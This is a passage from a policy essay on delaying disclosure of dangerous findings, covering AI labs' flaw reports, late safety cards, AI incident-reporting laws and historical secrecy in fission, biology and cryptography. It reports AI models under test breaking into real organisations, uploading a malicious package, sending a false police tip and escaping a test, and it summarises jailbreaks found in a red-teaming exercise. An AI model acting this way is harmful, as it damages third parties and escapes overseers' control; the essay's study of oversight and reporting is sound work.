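This works only for an attack that someone can carry out. If the December weaknesses reduce the computation an attack needs but leave it impractical, the laboratory would need a more elaborate proof. It would have to show that a public checking program ran its secret procedure on small test keys and got the right answers within a stated number of steps. Cryptographers would still have to judge whether the reduction carries over to full-size keys. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the related point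 that even a formally verified mathematical proof doesn't necessarily have the security consequences people attribute to it. Either kind of proof would also confirm which algorithm is weak and roughly how weak, so it suits a holder who wants to hide only the method.

### The objection that outsiders must trust the firm

The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this concern about Anthropic's software findings long before the cryptography warning. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he saw something "fishy" in the data, since the model had supposedly found many dangerous flaws and almost none had been patched. He thought it was a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". Anthropic also benefits if people believe its model is uniquely powerful, and it controlled nearly all the evidence for that belief.

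Schneier added that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied under the post that Schneier couldn't know that either without the unreleased data, which he lacked just as the public did.

Anthropic can reply that it publishes running totals and discloses its findings as their deadlines pass. This reply has become stronger since June. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of its reports, and its findings had received 733 identifiers in catalogues of software flaws. Only some of those records are public so far, but Anthropic lists them and anyone can look them up. Slow patching also turned out to have an ordinary cause, a shortage of people to review and fix code.

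The totals still depend on Anthropic, which chose and engaged the six security firms that check the findings. The firms' 94% confirmation rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slower, measure. Later publication is a good check only if the holder sticks to a date. Anthropic had let some of its software deadlines pass, and neither company has set a date for the cryptographic weaknesses.

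### What a reviewer under secrecy could add

The ledger allows a stronger check. An independent reviewer could pick 100 entries at random, have Anthropic privately reveal their texts, confirm that the texts match the hashes, and judge for themselves whether each flaw is real. If 90 were real, the share of real flaws in the whole ledger would very probably be between about 83% and 94%. Anthropic couldn't steer the result, because it committed to the texts before the reviewer chose the entries. The reviewer could publish the percentages without naming any project.

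The two bodies that have vouched for the findings about the December weaknesses are the NSA and the NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals-intelligence agency. Both employ people able to judge the work, but their governments could use such a weakness to read other countries' messages. Past official secrecy in cryptography has also left many researchers wary of both agencies. A reviewer with no interest in using the weaknesses would be more believable.

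One existing candidate is the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), more than 20 cryptographers from several countries who serve in a personal capacity. It assessed the lattice papers and published its view on the day Anthropic released them. With access to the December findings, such a group could say whether the weaknesses are real, roughly what resources an attack would take, and whether P-384 and RSA are adequate until post-quantum certificates arrive. CIRG has asked the laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each. That record of failed attacks would help everyone who must now rely on the new standards, and most of it could probably be public.

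Every extra reader adds risk, as Hoskinson's post showed. Even announcing CIRG before its assessment was ready added to the rumours, because people took the formation of an expert group as a sign of catastrophe. Knodel thinks it showed that the system was working. A standing group that reviews every such finding, including routine ones, would attract less speculation than one formed over a weekend.

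The group would also need the right to publish a short statement without the firms' approval. Otherwise, its silence might only mean that a firm had refused. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* (2026) recommends brief, dated assessments that set out what is known, who has checked it, what remains confidential and when to expect the next update. Its model is the reporting of the risk from asteroid 2024 YR4. In February 2025 the European Space Agency published a 2.8% chance that the asteroid would hit the Earth, and cut that to 0.001% a week later as observations improved. Cryptographers could publish revised estimates in the same way, though they can't publish the underlying observations as astronomers do.

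## Delaying evaluation results and incident reports

Outsiders can sometimes rediscover a software flaw or guess which algorithm is weak, but they are much less likely to learn the results of a developer's own tests or what its model did when only the developer can read the logs. The developer usually decides when to publish test results and incident reports, and either may embarrass it.

### Testing before a release, or publishing after it

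A company that says its evaluation needs more time may hold the model back until testing is finished, in which case nobody outside the company is exposed to any dangers the tests might find. If it instead releases the model and promises the results later, users are exposed during the wait, and the results arrive too late to affect the decision to release. The testers' report on Kimi K3, by contrast, came out while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights.

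Developers usually publish their test results in a document called a system card or model card. In 2025 three large developers published one weeks after the launch:

| Product | Launch | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

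Grok 4 is the clearest case of a model released without a safety report, because xAI sold it to the public from the start. OpenAI first offered deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, only to subscribers paying $200 a month. It published the safety report on the day it extended the service to cheaper plans, so most users had the report when they got access. Google called its first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said it had already tested the model.

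If Google had finished its tests before launch, the late model card didn't expose anyone to an untested model. But for three weeks nobody outside Google could check the results, and outsiders can't tell from a late card whether a company was slow to run its tests or only slow to write them up. They could tell if the card gave the date of each test.

A California law that took effect on 1 January 2026 has since closed most of the gap. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model (McGuireWoods, 2025). Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it doesn't count as deployment, so a developer might still try to call a public launch "experimental". That would be hard to defend if many people use the model for ordinary work.

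### A government report that never came out

In October 2024 about 40 researchers spent two days in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming several AI systems, which means trying to get round their safeguards. The standards agency NIST organised the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The systems were Meta's open-weight model Llama, a video-avatar generator from Synthesia, a platform for building AI models and a security product. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the teams found 139 new ways round the safeguards. Llama, for example, would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The teams also tested NIST's own framework for managing AI risks, and some of its categories were reportedly too vague to use.

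NIST never published the report. People familiar with it told WIRED that officials had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very hard to release under President Biden too. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity, and another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, so these explanations are unconfirmed. In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), another participant noted only that the month was January 2025 and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

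None of these is a security reason, although a list of 139 working tricks would help people who want to misuse the systems. But company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could start on fixes at once, and they had ten months before WIRED's story appeared in August 2025. NIST could then have published the findings by type, without the exact prompts. This would have given away little, since researchers at Brown University had shown in 2023 that translating a request into a less common language often got past GPT-4's safeguards.

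Withholding the report mostly kept its findings from people who could have used them. Other developers' systems probably had similar weaknesses, and companies running their own copies of Llama needed to know about theirs. Readers of NIST's framework might also have wanted to know which parts of it didn't work. Some early results later came out by other routes, but the official report had no publication date, and what may have begun as a delay until after the inauguration became permanent.

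### Finding out late and telling people late

During 2026, several companies found that models under test had acted on real systems belonging to other people. Anthropic's disclosures include enough dates to show where the delays occurred.

| What Claude models did | When | Anthropic found it | It told those affected | It told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into three organisations during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it couldn't reach one of them | 30 July |
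| Broke into other real systems in a similar test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October, without naming the department |

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page gave no description. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* reports that the police site flagged the tip as spam and that it never reached the centre that vets tips. The police department still called the "two-month delay in detecting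 and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

That complaint combines two delays. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the tip arrived, but it did not know about the tip for the first 72. Only the remaining nine days were late reporting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic says it told the police on 8 October, as soon as it had finished its technical review, while the police give the date as 7 October. But the police needed only the date and time of the submission and a request to ignore it, which Anthropic could have sent on 29 September without waiting for the review. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives might have spent the extra week investigating it.

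The break-ins follow the same pattern. At least 85 days passed between the earliest of the three and its discovery, and only six between discovery and publication. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why the company took so long to notice. It had been monitoring its internal coding agents but had missed evaluations, especially those in environments built by outside firms. For most evaluations, it had only run automated checks on a sample of the records afterwards.

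Google's model Gemini guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May. Bot Mutiny relays a report that Google disclosed this only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. If Google noticed the intrusions at the time, it reported them about four months late.

Better monitoring, rather than a reporting deadline, would shorten the 72 days. Anthropic has since built a system that monitors hacking tests as they run, blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. The company has also asked outside testers of its unreleased models to monitor their runs continuously.

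### What the law requires in December 2026

Three jurisdictions have rules for reporting serious incidents with the largest AI models, though New York's is not yet in force. These rules are separate from the European duty to report exploited software flaws.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
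| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the National Law Review, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York gives developers 72 hours after they identify an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

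The European code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. Barring exceptional circumstances, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or basic rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

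The triggers for mandatory reporting are narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, summarises California's list, which includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", roughly a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's definition is very similar. No injuries have been reported from the incidents in Anthropic's table, and the company found no attempt at concealment in the break-ins, so probably none of the incidents had to be reported in California. The European five-day rule comes closest to applying, but it is unclear whether it covers a break-in by a model that wasn't yet on sale.

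California's statute, which CounselStack reproduces, does not provide for postponing a report until an investigation ends, but the developer may file an amended report when it learns more. The public waits much longer than officials do, because the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and, from 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized yearly summary. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity or public safety.

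All three deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't limit the longest delay in the Philadelphia case, which came before discovery. Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline and missed New York's, if either had applied. A developer that rarely reads its logs will discover few incidents and so have few to report. Legislators could require developers to check the records of autonomous runs within, say, two weeks. A smaller fix would be to ask for the date of discovery on the reporting form. The four items California's statute requires on that form include the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so officials can't tell from them whether a report is on time.

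On the day the October disclosures appeared, the US administration began requiring AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. This requirement fits the incidents of 2026 much better than the state laws do, because it applies even when nobody has died. But the White House did not name any penalties or means of enforcement in its statement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. In November the same White House task force urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

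### Whether to wait for the full investigation

Anthropic's first report is good evidence for waiting. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared six days after the discovery and described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, the models had been told it was not, and they supposedly thought real companies were part of the exercise.

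On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that. It now thought that the models had been biased towards believing they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against it, and had pursued their task recklessly. Mythos 5, for instance, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. When researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose. Because of the hurry, its first search covered only about 141,000 records and missed a fourth break-in. A later search covered about 481 million. The September account also mentions deleted records at one victim, which the July account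 did not mention.

For 41 days, then, the public had an account that was too favorable to the models and to the developer's training methods, though harsher on its operations. But the July report was right that the break-ins had happened and about how the attackers got in, which were the facts the victims needed. Most of its mistakes were in the explanation, which could have been published later.

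The best evidence for publishing quickly comes from the same weeks. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic started checking its own records two days later, found the three break-ins on the 24th and wrote to the victims on the 27th. The two organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. If OpenAI had spent two months investigating before it published, those organisations might have gone two more months without knowing that an intruder had their passwords. Anthropic's vetted partners, who use Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards, also had an interest in knowing that it might attack targets outside its task.

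Publishing details is less likely to help imitators here than with software flaws, because the models mostly used weak passwords, unprotected access points and other basic techniques that any competent attacker knows. Anthropic evidently thought the risk small, since it published a transcript of the PyPI attack, the incident that worried it most. Naming the organisations involved is more sensitive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out their names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. One was a university whose server let Claude run commands on it. Withholding the university's name makes sense until it has repaired the server, but not for long afterwards.

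The main reason not to let developers choose when to disclose is that disclosure embarrasses them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, found it encouraging that Anthropic had come forward, but said the case showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. Most outsiders can only count disclosures, which is misleading because a company that searches 481 million records will report more incidents, and get worse headlines, than one that checks a sample.

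Limits on liability could offset some of the incentive to delay incident reports, if companies got them only for reporting promptly. A company would qualify if it told victims within two days of discovering an incident and regulators within two weeks. The first notice would need to include only the dates, the system affected and what the victim should do. After the investigation, the developer could publish its explanation of why the model misbehaved, and an outside reviewer could check both the notice and the explanation.

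## Delay in nuclear physics, biology and cryptography

Scientists withheld dangerous results long before AI laboratories existed, and enough time has passed to see how some of those delays turned out. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission out of journals in 1939. Biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974 and disagreed over whether to publish two influenza papers in 2012. Cryptographers at IBM and in British intelligence kept discoveries secret for about twenty years.

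### Three questions about dangerous knowledge

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare such cases. It followed the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". A graduate who helped replicate the model objected that several months was too long, because researchers often keep a software flaw secret for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software flaws apply to other kinds of knowledge.

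Their framework can be summarised as three questions. Would attackers get the knowledge without publication, by discovering it or learning it from one another? Can defenders understand it and act on it? Does a fix exist, and can it reach everyone cheaply? For most software flaws the answers favour publication, at least once the vendor has had time to write a patch. They don't favour publishing a uranium centrifuge design, because it would help a country build a bomb but wouldn't help it improve its shelters.

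Locks fall somewhere between these cases. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and landlords can't update locks with a download, as they could software. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

Publication most helps people who can use a result but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wider for a finished exploit, which even beginners can use, than for a theoretical insight, which is useful mainly to experts.

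Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the common argument that researchers may as well publish because someone else soon will. They would rather researchers ask what rule the whole field should follow. Commey counts a rival's release as one way attackers can get a substitute. That approach suits a laboratory with no influence over its rivals, which has to take their releases as given. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach suits a government that can bind every laboratory, since it shouldn't excuse one laboratory's release because others would release too.

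### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1946

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time.

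In January 1939 news reached New York that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. If each split released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction would follow. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same problem, but said only that he might send a cable about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about fission without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission does release neutrons.

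The Columbia group had just found the same thing. Germany had occupied the rest of the Czech lands on 15 March, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a physicist working with Szilard, cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them until they were sure that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support.

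Joliot refused. His group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported similar work in Washington. Szilard answered that the Washington work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot still favored publishing in his final cable. In a letter later that month, Joliot accepted the principle of a pact but wrote that it would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question.

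The French had other reasons too. They thought a bomb was many years away, they needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and they doubted that two refugees could speak for American physics. A cable from Fermi might have persuaded them.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. The pact might have delayed these programmes by some months, since Weart found only two groups in the world doing this experiment. It probably could not have delayed them much longer, because German chemists had themselves discovered fission.

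#### The system that worked, a year late

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. The US government left the decision to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor could work. Columbia asked Fermi, who was furious, to keep secret his measurement of how few neutrons carbon absorbs. Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission, now called plutonium.

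In June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, and had not seen what their discovery meant for fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and the protests helped get this arrangement adopted. Breit's committee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated the others to a limited number of researchers. He told editors he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

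Nobody set an end date for the delay. The *Physical Review* published Turner's paper in 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan. The committee could have released any withheld paper earlier, but nobody could undo the publication of the neptunium letter.

The carbon measurement is the best evidence that the secrecy affected a rival. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and very pure graphite, a form of carbon, does this. German physicists did their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may be too strong, since some later historians argue that the German army learned that purer graphite would work and decided it would cost too much. The secrecy also kept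 a useful result from friendly scientists in France and Britain, who neglected carbon too.

The halt in publication also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The order failed because another source published the information. Pierce (1984) notes in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that the government then asked the court to lift the order.

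### Biology: experiments, papers and money

Biologists and their governments have delayed three different things, which makes these cases easy to confuse.

| Question | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | H5N1 influenza papers, 2011–12 | US funding pause, 2014–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone hold back? | Two kinds of experiment | Details of two papers | Federal money for some virus experiments |
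| Who held it? | The scientists themselves | The authors and two journals, on a federal board's advice | The US government |
| Who got it early? | Nobody | Board members and the journals' reviewers | Projects with an exemption |
| What ended the delay? | A conference that agreed on precautions | A second vote by the board | A new review process |
| Can anyone undo the ending? | Yes, by stopping the experiments again | No | Yes, by stopping the money again |

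#### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined together from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. They feared that such bacteria might escape from a laboratory and infect people.

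By most accounts, scientists in universities and companies observed the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace it with precautions that matched the risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the expected dangers failed to appear.

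The moratorium lasted about seven months and ended with a meeting its organisers had planned to write the replacement. Conditions were favourable because few laboratories had the technique, the people asking for the delay were the ones who would lose by it, and nobody had a product on sale. The moratorium dealt only with accidents. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union was building up a secret programme to develop them, which later used genetic engineering.

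#### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study human flu. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Fouchier had already announced his result at a conference, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, so people knew the virus could be altered this way before anyone discussed whether to publish the methods.

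The government asked an advisory board for its opinion, though the board could not stop publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012 it reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

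The authors had revised their papers between the votes, and the board now thought the work less dangerous than it had seemed. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. A meeting at the World Health Organization had also called for full publication. Nobody had found a way to make redaction work. *Science* had agreed to redact only if the government wrote a plan for giving the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. In *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), board member Ken Berns said that there was no good international mechanism for this and that no agency was willing to take it on.

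*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes two arguments Fouchier made for publishing. He thought terrorists had much easier options than altering bird flu. He also wanted laboratories in affected countries to be able to recognise the mutations in wild or farmed birds and stamp out an outbreak quickly. The second argument supports giving the details to those laboratories, not to everyone. But once the plan for selective sharing collapsed, full publication was the only way left to reach them.

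The pause in research lasted longer than the delay in publishing the papers. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in work that would make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. The pause lasted a year, and the US health department used the time to draft seven conditions for funding such work. Epstein considers the most important condition to be that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Building a virus that is very unlikely to evolve naturally creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the research would prepare people for an outbreak that could start only in a laboratory.

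#### The funding pause

In 2014 leading US government laboratories reported that staff had shipped live anthrax in place of inactivated samples, found forgotten vials of smallpox, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. In October the White House stopped federal funding for experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy. That took more than three years, two international symposia, a contractor's risk analysis and another report from the advisory board. The pause stopped about 20 projects at first, and the NIH later let about half of them continue under an exemption for urgent work.

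Because of the pause, officials had to finish a review process before they could fund the work again, and that process covered more pathogens than the 2013 rules. Nobody can say whether the pause prevented an accident. It did not cover research funded by companies or other governments, and Epstein points out that even the 2024 replacement policy covered only research with US government funding. That policy also dropped the condition about viruses that nature could produce. In May 2025 a presidential order again suspended funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, pending another policy. An open-ended pause can force a government to write rules, but this one did not settle the dispute.

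### Cryptography: the longest delays

For much of the twentieth century, governments employed most of the world's skilled cryptographers, and those governments could keep a discovery secret for longer than anyone could in physics or biology.

| Question | Differential cryptanalysis | Public-key methods | Review of academic papers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone hold back? | A method of attack | A method of protection | Papers that might reveal too much | Strong encryption for foreign customers |
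| Who held it? | IBM, after talks with the NSA | GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency | Authors who volunteered | The US government |
| Who got it early? | IBM and the NSA | GCHQ's own staff | The NSA | Customers in the United States |
| What ended the delay? | Academics found it again | Academics found it again | The NSA's reply | New rules in 2000 |
| Can anyone undo the ending? | No | No | No | Only for new products |

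#### A defence without its explanation

In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. One reason was to resist a method of attack that IBM's team knew by 1974 and that academics later called differential cryptanalysis.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round, the cipher mixes in part of the secret key, then uses small lookup tables called S-boxes to turn six bits into four. An attacker who can choose which messages get encrypted picks pairs that differ in a known way. The same key is mixed into both messages in a pair, so it cancels out when the attacker compares them. If some differences going into a table tend to produce particular differences coming out, the attacker can predict how a pair's difference will probably change from round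 to round and use that to work out the key.

Coppersmith (1994), who had worked on the design, explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* how IBM blocked differential cryptanalysis. For any difference going into a table, at most 8 of the 32 possible pairs can produce the same output difference, so each table a trail passes through cuts the trail's probability to a quarter or less. The team also designed the cipher so that a trail passes through at least 1.6 tables per round on average. The best attack has to follow a trail for 12 rounds, which takes it through about 19 tables. The trail's probability is then at most about (1/4)¹⁹, or one in 275 billion, if the tables are treated as independent, which is only approximately true. The attack needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which made it infeasible.

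IBM stayed silent after discussions with the NSA because the method works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if IBM had published it. DES users were therefore protected from the first day, but without an explanation. Many people suspected that the silence concealed a trap door. The weakness that ended DES was its short key, which everybody could see. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key by search in less than three days.

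The secrecy harmed designers of other ciphers. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and between 1988 and 1990 academics broke versions of it with the same family of methods. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir developed the attack on DES independently. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, they report that Coppersmith told them shortly before the book went to press that IBM had kept the attack secret for 18 years. Foreign intelligence agencies may also have found it in that time, but they would have had no reason to say so.

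#### GCHQ's public-key methods

GCHQ's case is different because it held back a means of protection. In 1970 James Ellis, a GCHQ employee, proved that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Cocks (1973) gave a practical method in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*. The receiver multiplies two large primes and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the primes. This is essentially RSA, which three MIT researchers published in 1977. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the key-agreement method that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published in 1976.

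The mathematics the British had discovered therefore stayed secret for only three or four years. GCHQ kept quiet about its own part until 1997, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Ellis writes in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that professional cryptographers normally reveal a secret for the sake of history only once nobody can benefit from keeping it. This rule makes no allowance for outsiders who could use the secret to protect themselves. If GCHQ had published, banks in the mid-1970s might have started work on public-key systems earlier, though few had the computers to use them widely.

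#### Asking authors to wait

Academic cryptography grew quickly after 1976, and the NSA worried that it would expose weaknesses in American codes or lead other countries to improve theirs. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned the engineers' society IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at a conference could break the arms-export laws. The conference went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' work. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device he had invented secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order within months, after protests.

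*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. A study group of academics and the NSA's lawyer proposed that authors send the agency their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody had to take part or follow the advice. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

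By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Pierce wrote in 1984 that researchers had almost entirely ignored the NSA's review scheme. That is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year, unless much of the total came from a few willing institutions. MIT, for example, already sent the agency all its cryptography research. Pierce also relied on a 1982 book, which may cover only the scheme's first months.

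The low number of objections fits what reviewers found in biology. Holtcamp cites a check of 734 research registrations in which 1.6% looked worrying at first and none did after a closer look. In a small field, reviewing everything to find a few dangerous papers is less of a burden than critics feared. But the NSA worried most that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and a voluntary system can't rule that out because authors can choose not to submit their work.

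#### Export controls

The US government also tried to delay the spread of strong encryption by treating it as a weapon. Firms could sell strong products at home, but in the early 1990s their exported versions generally used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French student found such a key in eight days with spare computers. Foreign intelligence agencies had their own cryptographers, so the people with weaker protection were mostly ordinary customers abroad and Americans who communicated with them.

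Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Investigators pursued him for three years and then closed the case without charges. The government's legal position was also weak. Pierce cites a 1978 Justice Department memorandum that concluded the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get a licence before publishing their own ideas. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) cites an earlier review's finding that security through secrecy would eventually weaken the United States.

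The government dropped most of the controls in January 2000, but the weakened products remained in use. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make many browsers and websites use the old export-strength keys, which their software still accepted. A restriction on protective technology can therefore do harm for years after it ends.

### The cases side by side

Applied to these cases, the three questions give very different answers:

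| Knowledge | Would attackers have got it anyway? | Could defenders use it? | Did a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a reactor, 1940 | Probably, but German physicists lost time on another route | Only to build a bomb first | No |
| How to make H5N1 airborne, 2012 | Few groups could have done it | Yes, laboratories that monitor bird flu | Partly: culling, drugs and vaccines |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Academics took about 15 years | Yes, anyone designing a cipher | Yes, better tables |
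| Public-key encryption, 1973 | Academics took three to four years | Yes | The method was itself a protection |
| A software flaw, 2026 | Often, sometimes within weeks | Yes, the maintainer | Yes, once users install it |
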